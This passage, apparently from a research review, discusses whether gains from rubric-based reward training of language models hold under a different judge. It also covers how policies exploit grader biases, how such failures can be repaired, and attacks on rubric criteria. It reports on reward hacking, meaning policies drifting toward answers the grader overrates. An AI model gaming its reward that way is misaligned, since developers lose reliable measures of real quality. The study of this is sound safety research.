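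*Autorubric* reports a small test of whether a gain from rubric training holds under a different judge. After training on 321 instruction-following prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy improved from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 other prompts, as scored by the judge used in training. When a different judge graded newly sampled answers, the gain fell from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The new judge may not explain the whole drop, because the answers changed too. The original gain was probably also overestimated, since the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints. The selected policy's answers to those prompts were a third shorter than the starting model's, so rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers.

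### Are these failures easier to repair than a scalar model's?

With either kind of reward, training moves the policy towards answers that the grader overrates. A developer can read a rubric and see that most of its weight rewards added content, or that three criteria repeat one another. The checklist study stopped its policies from writing overviews by adding one item to every checklist. With a Bradley-Terry model, the developer has to infer the misleading feature from the scores, collect or write pairs that counter it, and train again.

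Changing a criterion doesn't guarantee a better reward. In *PReMISE*, many attacks still succeeded after the criteria were rewritten to block them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving errors more weight and adding criteria against specific faults, but they did not train policies with either change.

A judge's bias is harder to repair because the developer usually hasn't trained the judge and can't inspect it. Replacing the judge can help a lot, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but better judges cost more and still make the same kinds of mistake. Combining judges removes only the errors they don't share.

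None of the seven studies described here trained a policy against a Bradley-Terry model for comparison. Four compared judges or ways of using them (Mahmoud et al.; Yang et al.; Wang, Hao et al.; Liu et al.), one compared ways of combining coverage with support (Wang, Yang et al.), and two used only LLM judges (*Autorubric*; Lyu et al.). Their results show that policies can exploit rubric-based rewards, but not whether this happens sooner or does more damage than with a scalar model trained for the same task.
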